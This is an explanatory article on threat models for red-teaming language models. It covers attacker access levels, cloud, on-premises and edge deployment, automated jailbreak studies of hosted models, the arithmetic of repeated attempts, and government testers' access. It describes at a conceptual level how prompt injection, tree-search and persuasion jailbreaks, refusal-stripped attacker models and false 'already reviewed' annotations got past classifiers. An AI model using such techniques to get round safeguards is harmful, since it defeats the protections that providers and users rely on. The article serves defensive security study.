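# Threat models for red-teaming language models: how attacker access and deployment change what must be tested

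## What a threat model specifies, and where language models run

Red teaming means attacking one's own system, or a client's, as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. The name comes from American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet side. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and developers of large language models have done so more recently. These models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red teaming to finding new bugs and writing tests for them.

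A red team has to choose a specific attacker to imitate. A threat model describes that attacker: who they are, what they want, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. For example, a stranger with a chat window can only type, while an employee with a copy of the model can inspect and modify it. A filter that stops the stranger is irrelevant to the employee, who can run the model without it.

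The choice also depends on where the model runs. The same model may run in a vendor's data centre, in a hospital's server room or on a phone, and an attacker can reach different parts of the system in each case.

### From the prompt to the answer

People speak loosely of "asking the model", but a deployed model sits in the middle of a good deal of other software. Suppose a customer asks a shop's online assistant about a late parcel. The details and the order vary between products, but roughly this happens:

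1. The customer types into an application, such as a web page or a phone app. The application inserts the text into a larger template.
2. The template begins with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions: what the assistant is for, what tone to take, what to refuse.
3. The application may look up relevant documents, say the shop's delivery policy, and add them to the text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
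4. A safeguard classifier may check the input. This is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous.
5. Serving software queues the requests of many users and runs the model on its processors.
6. The model itself consists of weights, also called parameters: the numbers it learned in training. The serving software uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Whoever has a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.
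7. A classifier may check the answer before the application shows it.
8. If the assistant has tools, its output can also be a request to act: look up the order, run some code, send an email. The application carries out the request and feeds the result back in as new text. A system that goes round this loop by itself until it finishes a task is an agent.

The attack surface is every point where a given attacker can put something into such a system or get something out of it. It is usually much larger than the chat box.

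Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. This weakness affects nearly every step. The system prompt, the customer's question and a retrieved web page all arrive as one run of text, and only the model's training separates the parts it should obey from the parts it should only read. A user can exploit this with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give answers its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A third party can exploit it with indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in content, such as an email or web page, that a model reads while working for someone else.

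Verma and colleagues describe a test of a fictional food-delivery service built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Using only the chat box, the testers got the assistant to describe its internal functions and then to pass unchecked text into a database query. The damage came from what the application did with the model's output. Testing GPT-4 on its own would not have revealed this flaw, so Verma and colleagues want red teams to attack the whole application.

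### The five fields

A threat model has enough detail to plan a test if it specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, and resources, and what the defender can see and undo.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. Vassilev and colleagues sort goals into four kinds: disrupting a service, making it produce output that suits the attacker, extracting private or proprietary information, and getting around the restrictions on its use. Taxonomies differ in where they divide these kinds, and a plain description of the goal is more useful to a tester than a category. In one of Verma and colleagues' examples, a hostile journalist wants the model to produce a false statement they can print. A competitor may want the model's abilities and can try to copy some of them by distillation, which means training another model on this model's outputs.

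The usual measure of success is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or tested requests on which a stated judge scores the attack as achieving its goal. The choice of judge deserves as much attention as the rate. Verma and colleagues observe that one automated attack method relied on GPT-4 to decide which results were harmful, so it could be no better than GPT-4 at recognising them.

Knowledge covers what the attacker has learned about the system, including which model it uses, what the system prompt contains, whether there is a classifier, and how it works. Knowledge can far exceed access. For example, a former employee may remember the classifier in detail but only have access to the system through the public website.

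Access is what the attacker can reach, which the standard terms divide into three grades. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. An attacker with grey-box access also gets some internal information or control, such as token probabilities or a service for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. An attacker with white-box access can read the weights and the internal computations.

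A threat model needs a separate entry for write access, which is the ability to change the model's system prompt, training data, code or weights. Reading the weights lets an attacker calculate which inputs will defeat the model instead of guessing at them. Changing the weights lets the attacker remove the model's refusals altogether or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase sets off. Attackers often have read access without write access, or the reverse. An administrator may be able to edit the system prompt without ever seeing the weights. A thief who copies the weights can change the copy in any way, but not the model that the company's customers use. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers who can't modify anything may still gain a great deal from seeing the data, code or parameters, because the strongest attacks depend on that knowledge.

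Attackers can gain access without anyone granting it. A side channel, for example, leaks information through timing, data sizes or power use instead of through the intended output, and an eavesdropper can sometimes read that information without an account. An insider, by contrast, is someone, such as an employee or contractor, whose job gives them access that the public lacks. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to deployed language-model systems, includes careless and incompetent insiders as well as vengeful and greedy ones. That broad definition is sensible for a defender, but a red team can realistically imitate only insiders who act deliberately.

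Resources are what the attacker can spend. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists three limits besides knowledge: the number of queries, the computing power and the time. Simple arithmetic shows why the number of queries matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

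1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A success rate measured on single attempts is a poor guide to whether a patient attacker will succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries and about a 99% chance in five hundred. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from failures, which raises the odds, and a provider may close the account, which ends the series.

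A threat model should also specify the attacker's money and staff, which RAND, an American research organisation, largely uses to grade attackers. The demanding case is a persistent adversary, a well-funded group that gains access to a system and keeps that access for weeks or years.

The last field describes what the defender can do, and threat models in the research literature often leave it out. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, includes it and distinguishes defenders who can only filter a model's inputs and outputs from those who can also retrain the model or monitor its internal state. A company that rents a model from a vendor can usually only filter, even if it has a large security budget.

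Detecting an attack depends on what the operator logged. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, recommend that operators log retrieved documents, exact tool calls, user approvals and the model version, as well as prompts and answers. Otherwise an investigator may find a strange email in the outbox but no record of the web page that caused it. Undoing an attack is harder, since a fix may involve the system prompt, stored memory, tool permissions or weights. Operators can restore an edited prompt from a backup in minutes, but they cannot unsend an email or recall weights that somebody has copied.

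### Three ways of sorting attackers

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control. For generative models, the class that includes language models, they list four capabilities:

- training data control, the power to insert or change some of the training examples;
- query access, the power to send inputs and collect outputs, which is richer on services that also return token probabilities or let users adjust how the model picks its words;
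- resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that the model will read in use;
- model control, the power to change the weights, which anyone can have legitimately through a public fine-tuning service or downloadable weights.

Their separate list for predictive systems, such as spam filters and image classifiers, also includes source code control, which means tampering with the training program or a library it uses. Language models also run on code, so a tester has good reason to include this item for them too.

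This scheme describes attack techniques better than it describes attackers. Two attackers with the same control get the same label, even if one is a hobbyist and the other an intelligence service. The scheme also has no obvious place for an employee who rewrites the system prompt, since that person changes neither the training data nor the weights, and a system prompt is not really an outside document.

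Verma and colleagues sort attacks into five numbered boxes by point of entry, from the finished application back to the training process. Box 1 is the application's text field, which is open to anyone. Box 2 covers the programming interface (API) that developers use, with its extra settings, as well as stored numerical representations of text and substitute models on which an attacker can test attacks. Box 3 holds outside material the model draws on, such as search indexes, databases and web pages. Boxes 4 and 5 cover the weights, the training algorithm and the training data, where they expect attacks mostly from insiders and states.

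They present this as an order of increasing access. It works well for planning a test, because the tester can start at the box that matches the attacker and attack everything the attacker can reach from there. But it misleads as a ranking of attackers. Somebody who posts a web page and waits for a model to read it has entered at box 3 without the API account that box 2 implies. Even training data, which sounds as if only insiders could reach it, can be open to a stranger with a little money. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace what the sites contain.

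Natanzi and Tang begin with the attackers. Their table has seven:

- the ordinary user, who sends prompts and sees answers;
- the adaptive user, who sends many queries and refines them according to the responses;
- the outsider who controls content that the model may later retrieve;
- the attacker who influences training or evaluation data;
- the supplier of fine-tuning data, model updates or adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour);
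- the supply-chain attacker, who tampers with model files, software packages or plug-ins;
- the insider or operator, with privileged access to logs, prompts, data stores, model versions or deployment settings.

The table gives the access, typical attacks and relevant defences for each, which makes it the easiest of the three schemes to turn into a test plan. It has an obvious place for the employee who edits the system prompt, but no row for a network eavesdropper, a thief who takes the weights, or someone who has the phone the model runs on.

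Natanzi and Tang warn that the seven overlap, and that one person may pass through several. An attacker might begin as an ordinary user, plant text on a public page, wait for an agent to retrieve it, and then use the agent's behaviour to gain further access. A red team that tests each row separately will not find this route.

### Where black, grey and white box are too coarse

Most papers on attacks still describe the attacker as white-box, grey-box or black-box. These labels began as descriptions of what an attacker knows about a model. They work tolerably well for that purpose, but papers use them less consistently than readers tend to assume.

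Grey box is the least consistently defined of the three access labels. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a grey-box attacker knows, for example, a model's architecture but not its parameter values. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which applies the same labels to outside testers, counts access to token probabilities and fine-tuning as grey box, but Verma and colleagues count API settings that can reveal token probabilities as black-box access.

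"White box" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that an attacker can only read the model's internals or that the attacker can change them too. Two papers from May 2026 use the term differently. *SoK* gives its white-box attacker full access to the model's internals but assumes the attacker cannot fine-tune it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* lets its white-box attacker change any component, fine-tune the model and run it locally. A defence that withstands an attacker who can only read the model may fail against one who can modify it.

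Even a consistent scale would leave out the safeguards around the model. Two services may offer identical black-box access to the same weights, but if only one has a classifier in front of the model, they are very different targets. Safeguards are also separate from the weights. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* proposes guards before and after the model as protection in both the black-box and the white-box setting. This is reasonable for a hosted service, but an attacker who runs the model on a private machine can leave the guards out.

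Tools are missing as well. Natanzi and Tang note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The attacker knows equally little in both cases, and only the model's authority differs. Research has been slow to address this. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. They found that 66% dealt with weaknesses in how agents take in text, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, while only 4.7% dealt with what agents do, such as misusing tools or escaping from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain their actions.

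Time is the third omission. An afternoon of queries and a year of them are both black-box access.

Robotics researchers have already had to extend the scale. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) adds a "system-level adversary" who can reach network links, credentials, cloud services or the messages that robots send each other. It also treats physical closeness as a separate dimension, because a printed sign or a sound can be an attack if the attacker can get near enough. Physical closeness also matters when a stranger is holding a phone. The colours are still useful shorthand for what an attacker can learn about a model, and Vassilev and colleagues use them that way, listing capabilities separately.

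### Who controls the machine

A cloud deployment runs the model on a provider's servers, an on-premises deployment on the servers of the organisation using it, and an edge deployment on a user's device, such as a phone or laptop. For a threat model, the physical location matters less than who controls the hardware, weights, logs and updates. The table shows the typical arrangement.

| | Cloud | On-premises | Edge |
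|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The provider | The using organisation | Whoever holds the device |
| Weights | The provider, who need not show them to customers | The using organisation, which has a copy | A copy sits on the device; the holder may be able to extract it |
| Logs | The provider, who decides what customers see | The using organisation, if it keeps any | The device; its holder or malware may erase them |
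| Updates | The provider, for all customers at once | The using organisation, when it chooses to install them | The software's maker issues them; the device has to install them |

Each row affects the last of the five fields. A provider that finds a jailbreak can deploy a new classifier for every customer the next day. The maker of a model that runs on laptops can publish a fix but cannot be sure anyone will install it.

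The cloud column is a simplification, because an organisation can also rent bare machines from a cloud company and run its own copy of a model on them. The cloud company then controls the hardware, while the organisation controls the weights and the updates. This is common with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Such a model can appear in all three columns at once, and its developer may control none of the four things in any of them.

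Moia and colleagues examined how the threats to a system change with where it is deployed. They described a system by seven design choices, including where it runs, whether users share it, what tools and data it can access, and whether it keeps learning from its users. They built four scenarios from these choices. In one, a company trains a chatbot model from scratch on its own premises, using data from the public internet. Another is a chatbot that runs entirely on a user's device. The third is a problem-solving application whose model runs in a shared cloud, executes code and fetches web pages. The last is a personal assistant split between device and cloud, which takes voice commands and reads the device's sensors. They then analyzed each scenario with STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (acting without leaving proof), information disclosure,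 denial of service and elevation of privilege.

The threats depended on where the model ran. A model on a device is exposed to reverse engineering, and whoever holds the device can query it as often as they like, because no provider limits the rate. Malware on the same device can steal conversations or switch off the logging. A model on a server is exposed to attackers anywhere who can find its address, to people who intercept the connection, and to insiders at the company that runs the server. Impersonating a legitimate user scored 6.4 out of 10 for severity in the cloud application and 5.0 on the device, where the attacker needs to hold the device or get malware onto it. Moia and colleagues treat their scores as reference points, not measurements, and a difference of that size is weak evidence that the threat is more severe in the cloud.

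The main difference Moia and colleagues found between cloud and on-premises servers was trust. An organisation with its own servers has to buy, install and configure its own firewalls, authentication and access controls. A cloud customer gets most of these ready-made, though default settings may leave them weak, and has to trust staff it cannot choose or watch. The severity scale they used, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, does not account for this added reliance on the provider's staff, so the insider threat gets the same score in both places.

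The on-premises scenario also ends at training. None of the four scenarios covers a finished model that answers users from an organisation's own servers, so the comparison with cloud deployment rests on general reasoning about infrastructure. Systems split between a device and a server, like the personal assistant, are exposed to the threats of both.

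## Outside users who can only send prompts: tests of hosted Claude and GPT models

Anyone with a payment card can send prompts to a hosted Claude or GPT model and read the replies. This is called black-box access. The provider keeps the weights and classifiers, so an outside user who wants a forbidden answer has to get it through the wording of their prompts.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 with only an outside user's access. Franco reached all three models through the same commercial gateway, and the attacking software received only the text they returned.

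### How the study worked

Franco started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from hate speech and fraud to malware and child exploitation. An open-source program called HackAgent then attacked with four families of technique:

- H4RM3L puts the request into a fixed disguise, such as an encoding or a role-play template. Each request went out in six disguises, and nothing changed in response to a refusal.
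- PAP has an attacking language model rewrite the request once, in a persuasive frame such as a plausible professional reason for asking.
- PAIR has the attacking model read each refusal and try again, for up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams.
- TAP grows a tree of rewritten prompts, scores the replies, drops the weak branches and extends the promising ones, to a depth of three.

The attacking models were open-weight models modified so that they would not refuse to carry out the attacks. No human expert took part.

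During an attack, a fast automatic scorer rated each reply, and its ratings guided the search. Afterwards, five judge models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, reviewed every reply the scorer had flagged. Franco counted a reply as a jailbreak only if at least four judges rated it harmful.

How strictly success is defined can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the reply gave a specific and convincing answer. In a sample of 50 replies from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into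 English.

Franco's panel rejected many of the results that the scorer had flagged. For example, it upheld only 15.5% of the flagged PAIR results against Opus 4.8. The judges disagreed widely, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro classifying 66.5% of the flagged replies as harmful and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. The panel never saw harmful replies that the scorer had missed, so if its verdicts are right, the rates are lower bounds on the attacks' success. Franco read a small sample by hand and found no systematic over-counting, but nobody has checked the verdicts on a large scale.

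### What the attacks achieved

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (tree search) | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| PAP (one persuasive rewrite) | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | not run |
| H4RM3L (fixed disguises) | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |
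| TAP and PAP together | 902 of 15,652 (5.76%) | 426 of 15,652 (2.72%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.19%) |

These add up to about 149,000 attempts, but one attempt can involve many prompts. A PAIR attempt can use 96, and a TAP attempt covers a whole search tree. The 8.52% for TAP against Opus 4.8 is therefore the share of requests on which an entire search succeeded. Successful searches usually succeeded early, and about half of the TAP successes against both Fable models came at the first of the three steps.

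Fixed disguises have almost stopped working on these models, though tests on small models can suggest the opposite. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) assumed the same text-only attacker but tested seven small open-weight models on their own machine. Disguised requests were the most successful type of attack, at 62.3%, although their judge rated only 7.1% of the replies fully harmful. A red team that took its attack list from that study would spend its time on the wrong attacks against Claude.

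The three Claude models also failed on different subjects, so organizations concerned about different harms, such as a bank and a newspaper, would have reason to choose different models. With TAP and PAP combined, Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of requests about phishing and ransomware and 21.9% of those about developing exploits, while both Fable models had failure rates at or near zero on these subjects. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. Fable 5 had the highest failure rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

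Some of Fable 5's lead came from empty replies, which it returned to 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that drew any text, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. An outside tester cannot easily tell whether an empty reply came from the model or from a classifier in front of it. The reply is useless to an attacker either way, but a developer who wants to know which layer produced it has to examine the system internally.

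Results for the same model depend heavily on how a test defines success. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that several hundred thousand automated prompts produced none against Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked across every field cost $58.

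Both results for Fable 5 can be true, because Franco counted any success on any request, including many on subjects that developers guard less closely. TAP got only four cybersecurity answers out of Fable 5. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), described this difference between subjects by the time it took to find a jailbreak, which was about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content.

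### Why Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are hard to compare

On the two attacks that all three models faced, Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst. It failed three times as often as Fable 5, and 18 times as often under one-shot persuasion. One possible explanation is that Anthropic made the model easier to persuade.

But Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later, with a different attacker. The first round used a modified Qwen3-32B to write the attacks, and the second used a modified Qwen3.8-27B, because the older model was no longer the strongest available. A better attacker's persuasive prompts will work more often, even on an unchanged target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) studied more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models and found that attackers with higher scores on a general test of ability succeeded more often. Franco's figures therefore compare one attacker-and-target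 pair with another.

Franco acknowledges this and gives three reasons to think that the attacker does not explain everything. The reasons are of uneven quality.

One is that a stronger attacker should help about equally in every family of attack, whereas the gap is very large for persuasion and small for tree search. (Franco's discussion of limitations gives the tree-search gap among answered prompts as zero, but the results give 9.7% against 12.1%.) But a stronger attacker may not help equally. PAP gets one chance, so its success depends on how well the attacker writes, while TAP lets a mediocre writer try several versions and keep the best.

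Another argument is that child-safety failures under TAP fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker is very unlikely to have caused. This is good evidence that the target changed too, but it doesn't help much in estimating how much of the persuasion gap came from the target. The last argument is that the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. But size is a weak guide to capability across several generations, and Franco switched because the old attacker had fallen behind.

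Franco also changed the scorer for the Fable 5.1 tree search, having the attacking model score its own results. The panel upheld 93.8% of the results the attacking model flagged, compared with 59.9% of those flagged in the Fable 5 search. The new scorer may have been stricter and missed more successful attacks, which would make Fable 5.1 look more resistant to attack than it is.

Franco concludes that the direction of the change is defensible but not its size. That seems about right for persuasion, where the gap is very large, but for tree search even the direction is doubtful. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco has not done so. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem, because both faced the same attacker in the same round.

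### What repeated tries do to the risk

An attacker who fails can ask again. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that one persuasive rewrite has a 7.63% chance of working on any request to Fable 5.1, and that every try is independent. The formula for repeated attempts then gives the chance of at least one success in ten tries:

1 − (1 − 0.0763)^10 ≈ 55%.

After thirty tries, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 91%. At Fable 5's rate of 0.42% per try, the chance after ten tries is only 4%, and the attacker needs about 165 tries for a 50% chance. A low success rate per try gives the defender more time, but the benefit depends on how the defender uses it.

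The calculation makes two wrong assumptions. One is that every request is equally hard. A test that tries each request once cannot distinguish between two cases with the same 1% average success rate. If each of a thousand requests has a 1% chance of working, a hundred tries at each would succeed at least once on about 630 of them. If ten requests work every time and the other 990 never do, a hundred tries at each would succeed only on those ten.

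*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by giving each request its own unknown chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, *α* and *β*. The expected share of requests cracked within *N* tries is then

1 − B(*α*, *β* + *N*) / B(*α*, *β*),

where B is the Beta function. With *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 9.9, the average chance per try is still 1%, but most requests are close to impossible and a few are easy. A hundred tries at each crack about 22% of the requests instead of 63%, and five hundred crack about 33% instead of 99%. Growth this slow fits the pattern that Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) describe in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, where success ordinarily rises polynomially with the number of samples.

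Real data can be even more lopsided. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests worked on nearly every draw, while a large share never worked in a hundred draws. No single Beta distribution could fit these results, so the analysis had to add a separate group of requests with no chance of working.

The other assumption, that tries are independent, fails because attacks like PAIR and TAP use each refusal to revise later prompts. Judging errors also accumulate, so over enough tries even a judge that rarely errs will count some incoherent replies as successes. Nguyen and colleagues asked the small model Llama 2-7B the same 50 harmful questions a hundred times each, with no jailbreak. When they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, every question had at least one. Their stricter judge found at least one on half the questions, and some of the replies were incoherent.

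Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a draft industry scale for grading jailbreaks. A technique is rated less severe if it needs skilled prompting and many retries, and more severe if it works on the first or second try. The rating also depends on how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks it makes possible, and how easily others can obtain it.

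### What bans and monitoring change

The provider can also act between tries. In a hypothetical case, each try has a 1% chance of success, and the provider flags one in five failed tries and closes an account at the fifth flag. An attacker then gets about 25 tries per account and has about a 22% chance of success before the ban. The attacker would need four accounts to reach the 63% chance that a hundred tries would give without bans.

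When the provider bans accounts, the number of queries an attacker can send thus depends on how many accounts they can open. Accounts cost money, and opening them leaves traces such as payment details and network addresses. If the provider can link the four accounts, it can close them together. Some attackers can afford many accounts, such as the companies that have queried models in bulk to copy them.

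Providers can also make later tries harder. OpenAI has worked on making GPT-6 Astra's safeguards take earlier conversations into account, and it trained the model to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from users it has flagged as high risk. For those users, *p* falls as the campaign goes on. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test that sends each prompt from a clean account measures refusals but misses the effect of the flags.

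The evidence that account bans would stop a serious attacker comes mostly from tests in which the provider had switched bans off. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes months of testing by UK AISI. By the end, finding a universal attack that evaded all the safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off so many flags that an ordinary account would probably have been banned. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, UK AISI reported in February 2026 that an automated attack had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers with query access alone. However, the attack triggered many flags, and the accounts used were exempt from bans.

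Franco's study provides little evidence about enforcement. A routing bug cut short one PAIR campaign and another ended when the credit ran out, so neither ended because of a ban. Franco also notes that the study did not model system prompts, output filters or monitoring, all of which would lower an attacker's success in practice.

Monitoring catches people developing a jailbreak because they fail repeatedly, but it can miss someone who copies a finished one from a forum and may need only one try.

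The provider of a hosted model can restrict or change it for all users at once. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards with prompts. The model had found software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for all of them. Anthropic said that several weaker models could produce the same results and that the bypass exposed no unusual ability. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and access returned on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

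The fix, a new classifier, also stops more harmless coding requests. It made "Fable 5" a somewhat different target in July than in early June, so any attack success rate for a hosted model needs a date.

### What the government testers got in 2025

Franco had the same access as a customer, but the UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had much more when they tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025. Both companies described the work in September of that year, and both governments confirmed it. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mentions non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes concrete security improvements to CAISI's work.

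Starting in May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on what counted as misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the monitoring models that checked their prompts. On request, OpenAI switched off individual protections so that the testers could attack one layer at a time. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, including universal jailbreaks and configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI repaired the product, corrected its enforcement and retrained classifiers, and the testers attacked again.

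CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and later attacked the released product. It found two vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked their use. Combined with an attack that hijacked the agent, they let an intruder control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

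Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access to its Constitutional Classifiers, which safeguard its Claude models. The two institutes got prototypes, models at every level of protection from none to full, design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. Among other things, they found that false annotations, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the text, could get the text past an early version of the classifiers. They also found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards instead of patching only that vulnerability.

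The scores probably helped a lot. An ordinary attacker learns only that a prompt failed, but a tester who sees a score drop from, say, 0.98 to 0.90 knows that the last change brought the prompt closer to working.

### Should testers have more access than attackers?

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the advantages a company's own red team has over outsiders: access to the weights and training data, freedom from rate limits, private knowledge of the system, and the chance to test before release. Outsiders have advantages too, according to the paper. They need only one attack to work, may think of a harm that nobody inside considered, and can reuse attacks that worked on other models. A newer question is how much of the company's advantage to share with independent testers.

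*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three access levels, each of which combines access to the model with information and time:

- AL1 is black-box access with basic information, for minor updates and low-risk models.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the classifiers' responses, with more detail on how the system runs and how the company tested it. It suits models that are much more capable than their predecessors.
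- AL3 adds the model's internal computations, the classifiers themselves and the company's full test reports, for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Even AL1 gives testers much more than an ordinary user gets. It includes models without safety training, their raw reasoning, the ability to turn the classifiers on or off, and at least 20 business days of access before release. AL1 is "black-box" in the sense that testers can't access the weights, but the label could easily lead a reader to think that an AL1 test imitates an ordinary user. Franco had less access than AL1, and the 2025 government tests come close to AL2.

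The argument for giving testers the same access as an attacker is that their results then show how likely a stranger is to succeed, which is what most people want to know. OpenAI says of its own tests that UK AISI had information, tools and freedom from bans that outsiders lack, and that some of the failures it found would be much harder for real attackers to reach. Counting such failures would overstate the danger and could push a company into fixes that make its product worse for users, such as a classifier that blocks ordinary debugging.

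One argument for giving testers more access than attackers have is that testers have less time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI gave 16 researchers 40 hours with ChatGPT Agent, in which they found seven universal exploits. Attackers have as long as the model stays online, and there are many more of them. Inside information makes up for some of this, because testers don't have to spend time guessing what the classifier looks for. Anthropic found that its government testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They found flaws sooner, some of them before release.

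Wider access also creates risks, because an attacker could steal and use a tester's notes on how to beat a classifier, and someone with a model that never refuses could misuse it. *Expanding External Access* argues that companies can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting what each account can do and logging its activity.

Two results on GPT-5.6 show how much the two kinds of test can differ. Penligent, a security company, cites OpenAI's system card as saying that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. FAR.AI's automated toolkit, which imitates a low-effort attacker, later found none in GPT-5.6 Sol. Access explains only part of the difference, because OpenAI had blocked the reported attacks before FAR.AI's test, and FAR.AI says that a skilled attacker could find many more ways into some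 models than its toolkit did. Still, a company that had only FAR.AI's result would have thought its model much safer than UK AISI's result suggested.

Much of the disagreement goes away once testers say whether they want to find flaws or estimate risk. If testers with extra access break the system, a flaw exists, though an outside user might never find it. If they fail, that is fairly good evidence that the system is strong, but failure by testers with only an outside user's access and a week to work is weak evidence. Testers can sensibly start by looking for flaws with as much access as the company can safely give. They can then repeat the successful attacks from an ordinary account with bans switched on, counting how many tries each attack takes and how many flags it triggers. This second step is needed for a realistic estimate of risk.

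### Threat model: an outside user of a hosted model

- Goal: a forbidden answer. One usable answer is enough for some attackers, while others want a universal jailbreak that opens up a whole field.
- Knowledge: public documentation, published jailbreaks and whatever the refusals give away. The attacker does not know how the classifiers work.
- Access: black-box. Every prompt and reply passes through the provider's safeguards, which some contractors' traffic does not.
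- Resources: from a few dollars to several thousand, plus an open-weight model to write the attacks. Where the provider enforces bans, accounts can run out before money does.
- What the defender can see and undo: the provider can log every prompt and reply, link accounts, ban users, replace a classifier or withdraw the model for everyone. It cannot take back an answer, or stop people from passing on a jailbreak that works.

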